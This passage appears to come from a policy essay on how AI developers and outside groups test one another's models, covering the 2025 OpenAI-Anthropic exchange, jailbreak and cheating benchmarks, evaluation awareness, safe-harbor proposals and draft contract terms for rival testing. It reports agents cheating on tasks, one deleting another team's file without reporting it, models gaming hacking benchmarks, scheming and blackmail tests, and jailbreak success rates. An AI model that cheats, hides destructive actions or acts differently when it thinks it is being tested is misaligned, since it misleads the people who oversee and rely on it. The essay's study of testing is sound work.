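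Anthropic also left out o3-pro, a version of o3, because it was "not compatible with the API that our tooling best supports" (quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*). Anthropic's testing software mostly exchanged text with the models in a way that didn't follow OpenAI's API guidance, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results, and a grader may be biased toward behavior like its own.

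Some of Anthropic's tests used prefill, in which the tester writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. OpenAI doesn't offer prefill to outside customers. Unless it made an exception for Anthropic, Anthropic couldn't have run those tests on OpenAI's models in the same way as on Claude. If it did make an exception, other testers can't repeat the prefill tests on OpenAI's models.

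One problem with OpenAI's tests was that they were designed largely around weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Another was that OpenAI left out the developer message, an API feature that gives a business a separate place to put its instructions, because Claude has no equivalent. This made a large difference in the tutoring test. With a developer message, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75. Leaving it out made the test more equal but less like how businesses use OpenAI's models.

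Most of these known biases work against OpenAI's models, which makes o3's good results more convincing than Claude's. The automatic grader is an exception because it made errors more often when grading Claude. OpenAI said it was not aiming for exact comparisons and warned readers against drawing sweeping conclusions.

The tests could also miss rare behavior. A model that schemes in 1% of runs has about a 37% chance of not scheming in any of 100 runs. Both Opus 4 and o3 also sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like a test, which makes their results less reliable.

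The developers have since replaced all of these models, and at least one of the main results does not hold for their successors. *From 8B to Frontier*, a later study of 22 models from nine developers, used scenarios in which a model could commit blackmail, espionage or murder. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three newer Claude models misbehaved in 0 to 1% of runs under every set of instructions, even when the researchers told them that no human would review their actions. The scenarios were not identical to Anthropic's, and blackmail tests were well known by then, so developers may have trained their models specifically to avoid blackmail.

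*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four further kinds of failure in newer models from several developers, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A single round of mutual testing therefore loses much of its value within a year, because the models change and developers fix the known faults.

### What the agreement made possible

OpenAI and Anthropic could have run many of these tests without each other's help. The table gives a rough judgment for each kind of test, considering only whether an ordinary API account would have been technically sufficient.

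| Test | Tester and models | Enough with an ordinary account? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting secrets and following conflicting instructions | OpenAI on Claude | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | OpenAI on Claude | Partly: filters might have stopped replies that the model itself would have given |
| Factual questions | OpenAI on Claude | Yes |
| Scheming | OpenAI on Claude | Probably |
| Sycophancy, blackmail and whistleblowing | Anthropic on OpenAI's models | Mostly, apart from any tests that needed prefill |
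| Help with weapons, drugs or terrorism | Anthropic on OpenAI's models | Partly: filters or a suspended account would probably have interrupted the work |

A separate project lends some support to the entry for scheming. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, the company and Apollo Research report tests for covert behavior in Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google took no part in the 2025 exchange, so a tester evidently doesn't need a mutual agreement to study such behavior.

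Relaxed safeguards were the most important technical benefit, and they would probably matter more today. In September 2026, researchers tried to recreate a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They tested models on each of four steps in the incident, but strict safeguards against hacking often interfered with tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models (*OpenAI-HuggingFace*, 2026). They had to leave GPT-5.6 Sol out of two of the steps. Hugging Face had the same problem when it tried to analyze its own logs during the incident, so it used another model, GLM 5.2.

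The agreement also removed much of the legal risk that both companies' standard terms create, even for tests that any customer could technically have run. Without permission, Anthropic could have lost its OpenAI account for requesting help with biological weapons, and OpenAI would have had to rely on Anthropic accepting its reason for studying Claude.

A less obvious benefit was that each company had to respond to the other's results, whereas a company whose model is tested without an agreement can ignore what a competitor publishes. OpenAI discussed Anthropic's criticisms in its own report and said which ones it was working on. It also said that seeing its models in new scenarios had led it to re-examine some of its tests. Anthropic made a similar case for sharing ideas, arguing that there are more useful tests to try than any one group of researchers could think of by itself.

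The tests seem to have taken modest effort. OpenAI found them "overall straightforward to run" and thought that shared software and common standards would make another round easier. Anthropic stressed the value of publishing its test materials so that others could use them without an agreement between developers.

### The August cutoff

The joint tests were already over when Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team, which fits Zaremba's statement that the two events were unrelated. Zaremba expected competition to stay fierce while the safety teams cooperated. Anthropic still published its findings in late August, including that o3 was better aligned than Opus 4. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* nevertheless called the collaboration "intriguing" given the recent cutoff.

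The two companies could keep their dispute separate from the tests partly because the exercise had a limited purpose and involved a small group of people who knew each other's work. It gave OpenAI no lasting right to test Claude. Carlini hoped that OpenAI's safety researchers would keep their access, and told Zeff that Anthropic wanted to make such collaboration "something that happens more regularly". He and Zaremba both wanted the tests to cover more subjects and future models, and hoped that other developers would join.

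### No second round by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Anthropic and OpenAI repeating the exercise, or of any other pair of leading developers doing something similar. OpenAI has published further safety comparisons with Claude, but nothing published shows that they were part of a mutual exchange.

The two companies came close to a second agreement. Earlier in 2026, they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding deal to stress-test each other's models. The Information first reported the plan in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones, according to *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a brief report by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻. Both would also have promised not to keep the other's data from the tests.

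Like the 2025 tests, the proposal would have given access to models only after their release. It added a formal promise about data. If "data" included the models' replies, the promise would have reduced the risk that a tester would train on them, but it might also have forced the tester to delete the transcripts that outsiders would need to check its conclusions. If "data" meant the tester's prompts, the promise would have kept the model's owner from learning the test questions. A good contract would probably cover both prompts and replies, with an exception for evidence of serious faults.

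The companies abandoned the talks "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage, according to a summary quoted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article for investors. Ehsan suggests several possible obstacles. A tester could use the replies for distillation, and it would learn where a competitor's model is weak. A rival's warning would also create a written record that could be used in court if the developer released the model anyway and someone got hurt. Elon Musk, who supports mutual testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

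Ehsan concludes that mutual testing almost certainly can't remain voluntary, because a company that agrees to it takes on risks that its competitors avoid. The 2025 exercise is a counterexample, though it was a single round on models already in use, too late for a warning to affect their release. The liability argument also applies to tests by developers themselves and by hired evaluators, since these create similar records, but developers still run them. Liability is a plausible reason for a lawyer to object, but nothing published shows that it ended these talks. Competitors must also consider competition law before making agreements about their products.

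Cross-testing had more public support by the autumn. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, called it "the smartest safety idea in months", Ehsan reports. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said this had been going on for several weeks. The cooperation may yet lead to another exchange, which Google's participation would make broader than the first. By early December, though, the three companies had not published any results from testing one another's models as part of this cooperation.

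## What testers can learn without the developer's agreement

Leading developers are known to have tested each other's models by agreement only once, but outsiders regularly publish safety tests of closed models. Evidently, outsiders can still test the best-known models despite contracts and cutoffs. The published tests have serious gaps, most of which would remain even if developers deleted their non-compete clauses.

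### Testing models that are on sale

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how leading models behave on the company's safety tests. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The newest reports cover OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both about two weeks old at the launch.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, cheat on ordinary work. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

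| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between models ranked next to each other may be due to chance. Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't firmly rank it above Gemini 4 Neon. But the test clearly separates both models from Grok 4.7.

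The tracker's front page doesn't explain how Gray Swan gets access to closed models or mention any permission from their developers. Most of the standard contracts would not require permission for the cheating test, because it doesn't attack safeguards and its purpose is to publish results. The Grok terms may be the exception because they treat "performance information" as confidential, but Gray Swan publishes Grok's score and lets anyone reuse the data.

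Gray Swan's tests of chemical and biological safeguards are harder to reconcile with the contracts, because they consist of jailbreaks. Gray Swan has run them on 54 models, measuring how often a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, the rate is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even at 1.4%, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

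OpenAI's standard agreement forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures, so Gray Swan either has permission for these attacks or relies on OpenAI not to object. Developers almost certainly know about the attacks, since a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November drew 4,508 participants, who broke through models' safeguards 157,308 times in 5.7 million attempts. Permission is plausible because Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, although Faisal reports that the company pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. A researcher without such business ties can't assume that developers would be as tolerant.

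Those ties could also matter under the non-compete clauses. Gray Swan's December 2 changelog lists a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, and Faisal reports that Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. Both companies release their own models, so private advice to either on how to match Claude could breach Anthropic's ban on helping a competitor.

Outside testers can find problems that a developer's own report misses. The security company Dreadnode gave 22 leading models 23 hacking tasks (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the web for a published solution. Excluding those passes, the average was 26.1%. Kouremetis notes that Anthropic had reported near-perfect pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, without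 checking for cheating.

Dreadnode then repeated the tasks with two sets of instructions against cheating. Under the harsher set, which threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though in four models an instruction not to cheat increased it. The study ran each combination of model, task and instructions once, for a total of 1,518 runs, or 69 per model. An ordinary API account can handle that many runs, but they are too few to catch rare failures.

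Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had much deeper access to some models and found the same problem. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Testers with ordinary access were therefore able to find a fault that also matters to people with much deeper access.

Developers also publish tests of their rivals. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with three Claude models, for example, mentioned no permission from Anthropic.

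These publications show that outside testing is possible, but not how much of it the contracts prevent. Testers who gave up after reading the terms, or who withheld a result for fear of losing an account, leave no published record to count.

### What a paid account does not reach

A customer can't find out directly what a model would do without its safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. Both Astra models found a way to break in and completed the attack. AISI ran the tests with the models' hacking safeguards disabled, while a paying customer could have tested only the protected versions. AISI warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

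The proxy test that Bowen and colleagues used for chemical weapons only partly solves this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% of the mild chemistry questions correctly and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%, and each complied with fewer than 15% of the dangerous requests. Those figures don't show how much either model would have helped someone who got past its refusals. The developers' reports did not supply the missing information. Anthropic had reported only on versions of Claude that rarely refused, and Google had reported only on the protected version of Gemini.

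Testers without the developer's agreement also can't see most of a model's reasoning or internal activity. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic gave it API access with visible reasoning for 10 business days. Anthropic can also examine the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's results for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, readings of the model's internals indicated that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a substantive choice, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

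An outsider who sees Claude behave well cannot take such readings. Even with its access, Anthropic has not settled how far to trust the tests. cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes Claude's behavior, or in which direction.

Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation, whatever the contract allows paying customers to do. METR (2026) summarizes its tests on Mythos 5.2 and includes observations from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR worked unpaid, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text.

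Testers who cooperate with a developer can also end up relying on its information. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR supplemented this information with its own tests.

METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the company's report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic could redact confidential material, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. An API customer doesn't have comparable evidence to challenge such a judgment.

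When a developer sells a model only to chosen customers, most outsiders have to rely on accounts from people who have used it. Anthropic considered its Mythos Preview model so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Skeptics thought the company was exaggerating, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to try to settle the matter.

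Testers who are invited to examine a model may not get a precise answer either. METR examined an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated that it could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, with a plausible range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* attributes the difficulty to METR's testing method, which could not precisely measure a model this capable.

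### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's latest release combines several of these restrictions. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) announces one underlying model in two forms. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organizations must apply for it through programs for beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

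Price is only a minor obstacle to simple tests of Fable. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Asking Fable to repair 5,000 faulty programs would cost about $480 if each prompt and each reply were 2,000 tokens long. Long agent tasks would cost far more.

Fable is probably a good substitute for Mythos when studying many safety questions, such as flattery or cheating on office work, because the underlying model is the same. It is a poor substitute when studying biology and hacking. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that it had chosen a wide safety margin for Fable's filters, so they would block some harmless requests.

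One of Anthropic's own biology exercises produced findings that a Fable customer would miss. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages reporting that 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, though no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A customer who repeated the exercise with Fable would mainly be testing how well the filters worked.

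The release also has limits on AI research that apply even without an outside filter. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI providers have already used their control over access*, reports that during training Anthropic deliberately held back improvement in the skills that could most directly speed up the development of leading AI models, such as optimizing software for AI chips and improving the architecture of large language models. Anthropic estimated that the new models perform at roughly the level of Claude Opus 5.5 in these areas. It said the limits did not affect traditional machine learning or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

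Anthropic also sends a narrow category of requests to an older model, Opus 5, and says that users can see when this happens. Hetzscholdt's article, which carries the byline "By ChatGPT-6", is a second-hand account of these measures, so its details may be inaccurate.

Anthropic gives safety as the reason for the limits. If AI systems greatly speed up the development of more powerful ones, developers may have less time to find and fix dangerous behavior before the next model. METR's doubts about the early warning threshold suggest that this concern is at least partly genuine. But Hetzscholdt points out that a company trying to catch up with Anthropic in these areas gets less help from the new models than other customers do. The limits may therefore also benefit Anthropic commercially.

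### How built-in limits affect a measurement

METR has examined whether models refuse AI research work or secretly do it badly. According to Hetzscholdt, METR found in November that models frequently refused a handful of AI research tasks, and that some refusals came from the model itself. It also analyzed transcripts for signs that a model was deliberately underperforming and found no meaningful cases. METR acknowledged that it could have missed sophisticated behavior or a decision the model never put into words.

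Refusals make a score hard to interpret. Suppose a tester gives Fable 5.2 ten AI research tasks, and it solves six, fails one and refuses three. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 86% if the tester leaves them out. The first figure is a fair guide to what an ordinary customer gets. Neither figure shows how the model would have done on the tasks it refused, which may have been the hardest. If the model itself was refusing, switching off an external filter would not help.

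Anthropic's routing system causes less trouble as long as testers can see when it switches models. They can then mark the answers that came from Opus 5 and report them separately, though they still have no result for Fable on those tasks. If a developer switched models without telling the tester, the score would combine two models' abilities.

Training limits are harder to detect because the model may just do the work less well. A tester could compare Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on many kinds of task, including the two that Anthropic singled out. If Fable was clearly ahead on everything except those two, Anthropic's account would look more credible. But models often improve unevenly, so the comparison couldn't prove that training had limited Fable's abilities.

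Such limits could also distort outside estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot experiment, randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

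If METR repeated the experiment with Fable 5.2, participants might do no better than with Fable 5, because speeding up a training script may well involve the chip software that Anthropic singled out. An outsider could then conclude that progress had stalled. That would be wrong if Anthropic had deliberately limited the model it sold, especially if its own staff were using a version without the limit.

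METR's early tests of Mythos 5.2 seem to conflict with Anthropic's description. METR called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", and one of its main reasons was the model's strong performance on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The contest appears to require some of the skills Anthropic says it limited. The two accounts are compatible if Opus 5.5 was already better than Fable 5.1 at this work, which it may have been. The early snapshot METR tested in September may also differ from the model Anthropic released.

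In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) conclude from tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. Measurement is harder still when developers deliberately limit some of a model's abilities, even if they disclose the limits.

### Contracts and other controls

A useful way to judge the non-compete clauses is to ask what testers would gain if developers deleted them and changed nothing else.

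| What the tester wants to learn | Main obstacle | Would deleting the clauses help? |
|---|---|---|
| How often a released model cheats on ordinary tasks | Little for an independent tester; a rival may breach the terms by using the results to improve its own model | Yes, for rivals |
| Whether jailbreaks get past the safeguards | Separate bans on bypassing safeguards | No |
| What the model could do without safeguards | Filters, and the model's own training to refuse | No |
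| Whether the model privately recognizes a test | The owner withholds full reasoning and internal data | No |
| Whether the next model is safe to release | The owner has not released it | No |
| What Mythos can do in biology or hacking | Anthropic's approval of each applicant | Perhaps, if competition is a reason for refusal |
| What Fable 5.2 could have done in AI research without the limits | Anthropic's training choices | No |

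The clauses therefore matter mainly to rival developers, mainly because of what rivals do with their results. They do harm when a comparison exposes a safety weakness that the rival's engineers could fix. But they do little to explain why Gray Swan can't test an unprotected Mythos.

The other controls also have better safety reasons behind them than a clause that stops a rival from learning from a safety test, which mostly protects the developer's business. A filter that blocks help with a biological weapon protects the public from some customers. Turning it off for anyone who claims to be a tester would defeat its purpose, so the developer needs some way to decide whom to trust.

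The two kinds of restriction can still reinforce each other. A rival needs the developer's permission to test a model with relaxed safeguards, and the developer can refuse for commercial reasons while citing safety. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether safety was the real reason unless the developer published its criteria and applied them equally to rivals and independent testers.

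## The safe-harbor proposal and what it would change

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a paper by 23 researchers (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), proposed that AI developers make two voluntary promises to people who test their models in good faith. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue testers who keep to stated conditions, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend their accounts for testing. The proposal was meant for public-interest research, so it is not clear that either promise would help one developer test another's model. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*.

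### Suspended accounts and cautious researchers

Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had done this most often. Longpre and colleagues withheld most details to keep the researchers anonymous, but they described an artist who found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to start again.

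The rest of the evidence came from informal conversations with colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first people who tried a kind of test, then copied their methods. Others chose less dangerous subjects, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Many believed that knowing someone at OpenAI improved an applicant's chances of getting into its research programs.

This evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. The researchers acknowledged that their sample left out people who had given up on safety testing, so it may understate the problem. However, they were also campaigning for a change, and they said that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their examples of legal action came mostly from computer security and social media. People testing AI models seem to have been much more likely to lose an account than to be sued.

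### What seven developers offered in 2024

The proposal compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. None offered a full legal safe harbor for safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta protected research into traditional security problems, such as unauthorized access to accounts, but Anthropic and Meta kept "sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to offer a way to appeal enforcement.

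Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed deliberate attacks on its API if the tester immediately reported any harmful output. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute article, Cohere made no explicit legal promise to accompany this permission.

OpenAI read an early draft of the proposal and, in late January 2024, extended its protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The change shows that a developer will sometimes widen its terms when researchers ask. But a rival developer would have gained little from the protection for academic research.

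### What each side would promise

Under the legal safe harbor, the developer would promise not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It would waive contract terms that prohibit the research, but only for that research. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

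The technical safe harbor is less absolute, because the developer would only have to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize testers' accounts. The developer would also promise not to limit research for being "against the interests of our company", to run an access program with independent review, and to reinstate wrongly suspended accounts.

In return, testers would examine only the systems the policy covers, report faults promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid disrupting systems or harming users. A tester who came across other people's private data would have to stop, report it and delete any copies.

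Longpre and colleagues thought it essential that the company not be the only judge of good faith. They suggested that universities, nonprofits or a public body could approve testers in advance. Each organization would get its own API keys, choose its own researchers and answer for any misuse. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

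The proposal also includes a way to appeal suspensions. Researchers would register in advance, giving their names, institution, API key, timetable and the sensitive topics they planned to test. If the developer's systems flagged an account, the company would check whether it belonged to a recognized academic or research institution, whether the suspicious activity matched the plan, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. Ideally, an independent reviewer would hear any appeal within, for example, 30 days.

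Even a tester who passed all three checks could lose access for a while, because the draft procedure lets a company that "still has concerns" suspend the account and then contact the tester's supervisor. The technical safe harbor would give testers a fairer way to get a suspended account back, but it would not guarantee that they could keep their access.

### What the main developers offer now

OpenAI has added several programs since 2024, most of them narrow. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to o3-mini and other forthcoming models. On March 25, 2026, it launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026), which pays for reports of certain safety problems, such as web page text that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private bounties for them on subjects such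 as biological risk. The announcement contains no promise about lawsuits or suspensions.

OpenAI also relaxes some technical barriers for approved security professionals who use its models for hacking work. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber*, which dates from the time of GPT-5.3-Codex, says these users must still follow the company's usage policies and terms.

In August 2024, Anthropic announced that it was expanding its bug bounty for model safety. A government order later took Claude Fable 5 offline, and when Anthropic restored the model on July 1, 2026, it opened a new channel for reporting jailbreaks that unlock hacking abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reported that Anthropic was setting up a team to monitor these reports around the clock. Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for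 rating the severity of jailbreaks.

Google offers bounties for AI flaws, including three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, but directs complaints about harmful content elsewhere. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, pays invited testers and lets them choose their methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). But Google's own experts rate the severity of the findings and write the reports. xAI told the institute only that it had commissioned external testing. The current Grok terms let testers attack safeguards with written consent or as members of an official red team.

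The problem of where to send a report is still unsolved. In 2025, many of the people behind the safe-harbor proposal published work on reporting flaws in AI systems, and they have since built a tool based on it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and drew on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organizations. The systems had between 7 and 53 questions, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

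Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the same attack probably works on several companies' models. FLARE-AI lets a tester write one report, with only six required questions, and send it to several developers and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. But the tool does not protect anyone who uses it, and its creators still call safe-harbor protections "essential".

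HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programs for other companies, published the most promising standard commitment, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, and grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. The announcement does not mention suspended accounts. It names Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the commitment.

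It is also unclear who would settle a dispute. For the older version, which covers ordinary security research, HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* refers companies and researchers who disagree about good faith to common best practices, but it doesn't give anyone the job of deciding who is right.

### Whether a rival's staff would qualify

The proposed legal promise applies to "anyone conducting good faith research" and depends on what testers do, regardless of who employs them. An OpenAI employee who tested Claude for deception, reported the results to Anthropic and published them after 90 days could reasonably claim its protection.

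OpenAI's claim to protection becomes weaker if it then uses the results. The proposal borrows the US Justice Department's definition of good faith, under which a researcher must use the information "primarily to promote security or safety". A team that makes its own chatbot safer meets that requirement in one sense, but it also makes a better product. The waiver covers only the research, so Anthropic could accept the testing and still object to how OpenAI's engineers used the results.

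The technical safe harbor is harder for a rival to use, because the account must belong to a recognized academic or research institution. The institutions proposed are universities and organizations such as AI2, EleutherAI and Masakhane, rather than companies that also do research, such as OpenAI. AI2 and EleutherAI have trained their own models, so building models would not automatically disqualify a tester, but a company that sells a competing chatbot would have a much harder time qualifying.

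Under the 2024 safe-harbor proposal, developers would promise not to limit research because it goes against their interests. If they applied that promise to rivals, they could not turn a tester away just for being a competitor. But few developers would accept this without some protection against copying, which the proposal barely discusses.

### Terms that could work for rivals

A version for rivals would need to protect the tester's access and the owner's business at the same time. Eight terms would cover the main risks:

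1. A permitted purpose. The rival may test the owner's released models for safety, compare them with its own, and use the findings to fix safety faults in its own models. The non-compete clause does not apply to this work.
2. A ban on training with the results. No reply or grade from the owner's model may go into training another model. The only exception is a classifier that the testers use to score their tests.
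3. Separate teams and accounts. Named staff run the tests from registered accounts. Colleagues who build products see the written findings but not the transcripts.
4. A report to the owner first. The rival reports serious faults promptly and waits up to 90 days before publishing details that would help an attacker.
5. A right to publish. The owner may correct factual errors and ask the rival to remove dangerous instructions, but it may not block a score or a conclusion.
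6. Notice before suspension. The owner gives five business days' notice, with reasons, unless the account is causing serious harm. It may not secretly slow down or weaken the model instead.
7. An appeal. Someone independent of both companies decides within ten days whether the rival kept to the terms, and the owner restores access if it did.
8. Equal terms in return. The rival lets the owner test its own models under the same conditions.

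Developers have already written some of these restrictions. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) let researchers use o3-mini only for safety research, and barred them from distilling OpenAI's models or using outputs to train a model. But the terms gave researchers very little in return, and OpenAI could read their prompts, use any feedback without restriction, and end their access without notice.

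The permitted purpose is the hardest term to agree on. If a rival found that Claude was better than its own model at noticing when a user is thinking about self-harm, these terms would let its testers describe their model's weakness to their engineers, who could then write new training examples themselves. The testers could not give the engineers Claude's best replies. Anthropic would lose a small commercial advantage, but a rule that kept the rival's model worse at recognizing suicidal users would be hard to defend. Comparisons of coding or creative writing would stay under the ordinary contract.

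The owner would also need a barrier between its teams, because the rival's prompts reveal how the rival tests models. Google DeepMind does not normally log or keep its invited testers' prompts and replies, but an owner that kept no records of a rival's use could not check for copying. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. The most practical compromise is probably to keep the records for a fixed period and restrict them to a security team that does not train models or write test suites.

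A dispute in June 2026 shows why the rule about reporting first needs care. Amazon, which sells access to Claude and makes its own models, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026) reported that Amazon engineers gave their findings to the US Commerce Department on June 12. Within hours, the government restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return until July 1.

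In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had reviewed the report it believed was the basis for the order, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model had also written a working attack in one case. It is unclear whether Amazon told Anthropic before going to the government.

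A contract should not stop a tester from warning the authorities about an urgent danger, but it could require the tester to send the model's owner the same written evidence at the same time. In the Fable case, that would have let Anthropic respond to the details before or soon after the order, though it might not have changed the government's decision.

The right to publish would also allow more than many current programs do. According to Developments Today's *A bug bounty aimed at biology risk*, participants in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy makes sense for a method of getting weapons instructions out of a model, but not for the fact that such a method exists or how often it works.

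The ban on secretly weakening a model addresses a real concern. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew covert limits on what Fable 5 could do after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Under those limits, a tester with a working account could have published misleading results without knowing it, and a promise that covered only suspensions would not have helped.

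Ten days for an appeal is much shorter than the 30 days the 2024 proposal gave as an example. Claude Fable 5.1 was the newest version for just under ten weeks, so a tester who lost 30 days to an appeal would have missed almost half of that time.

### The five acts under these terms

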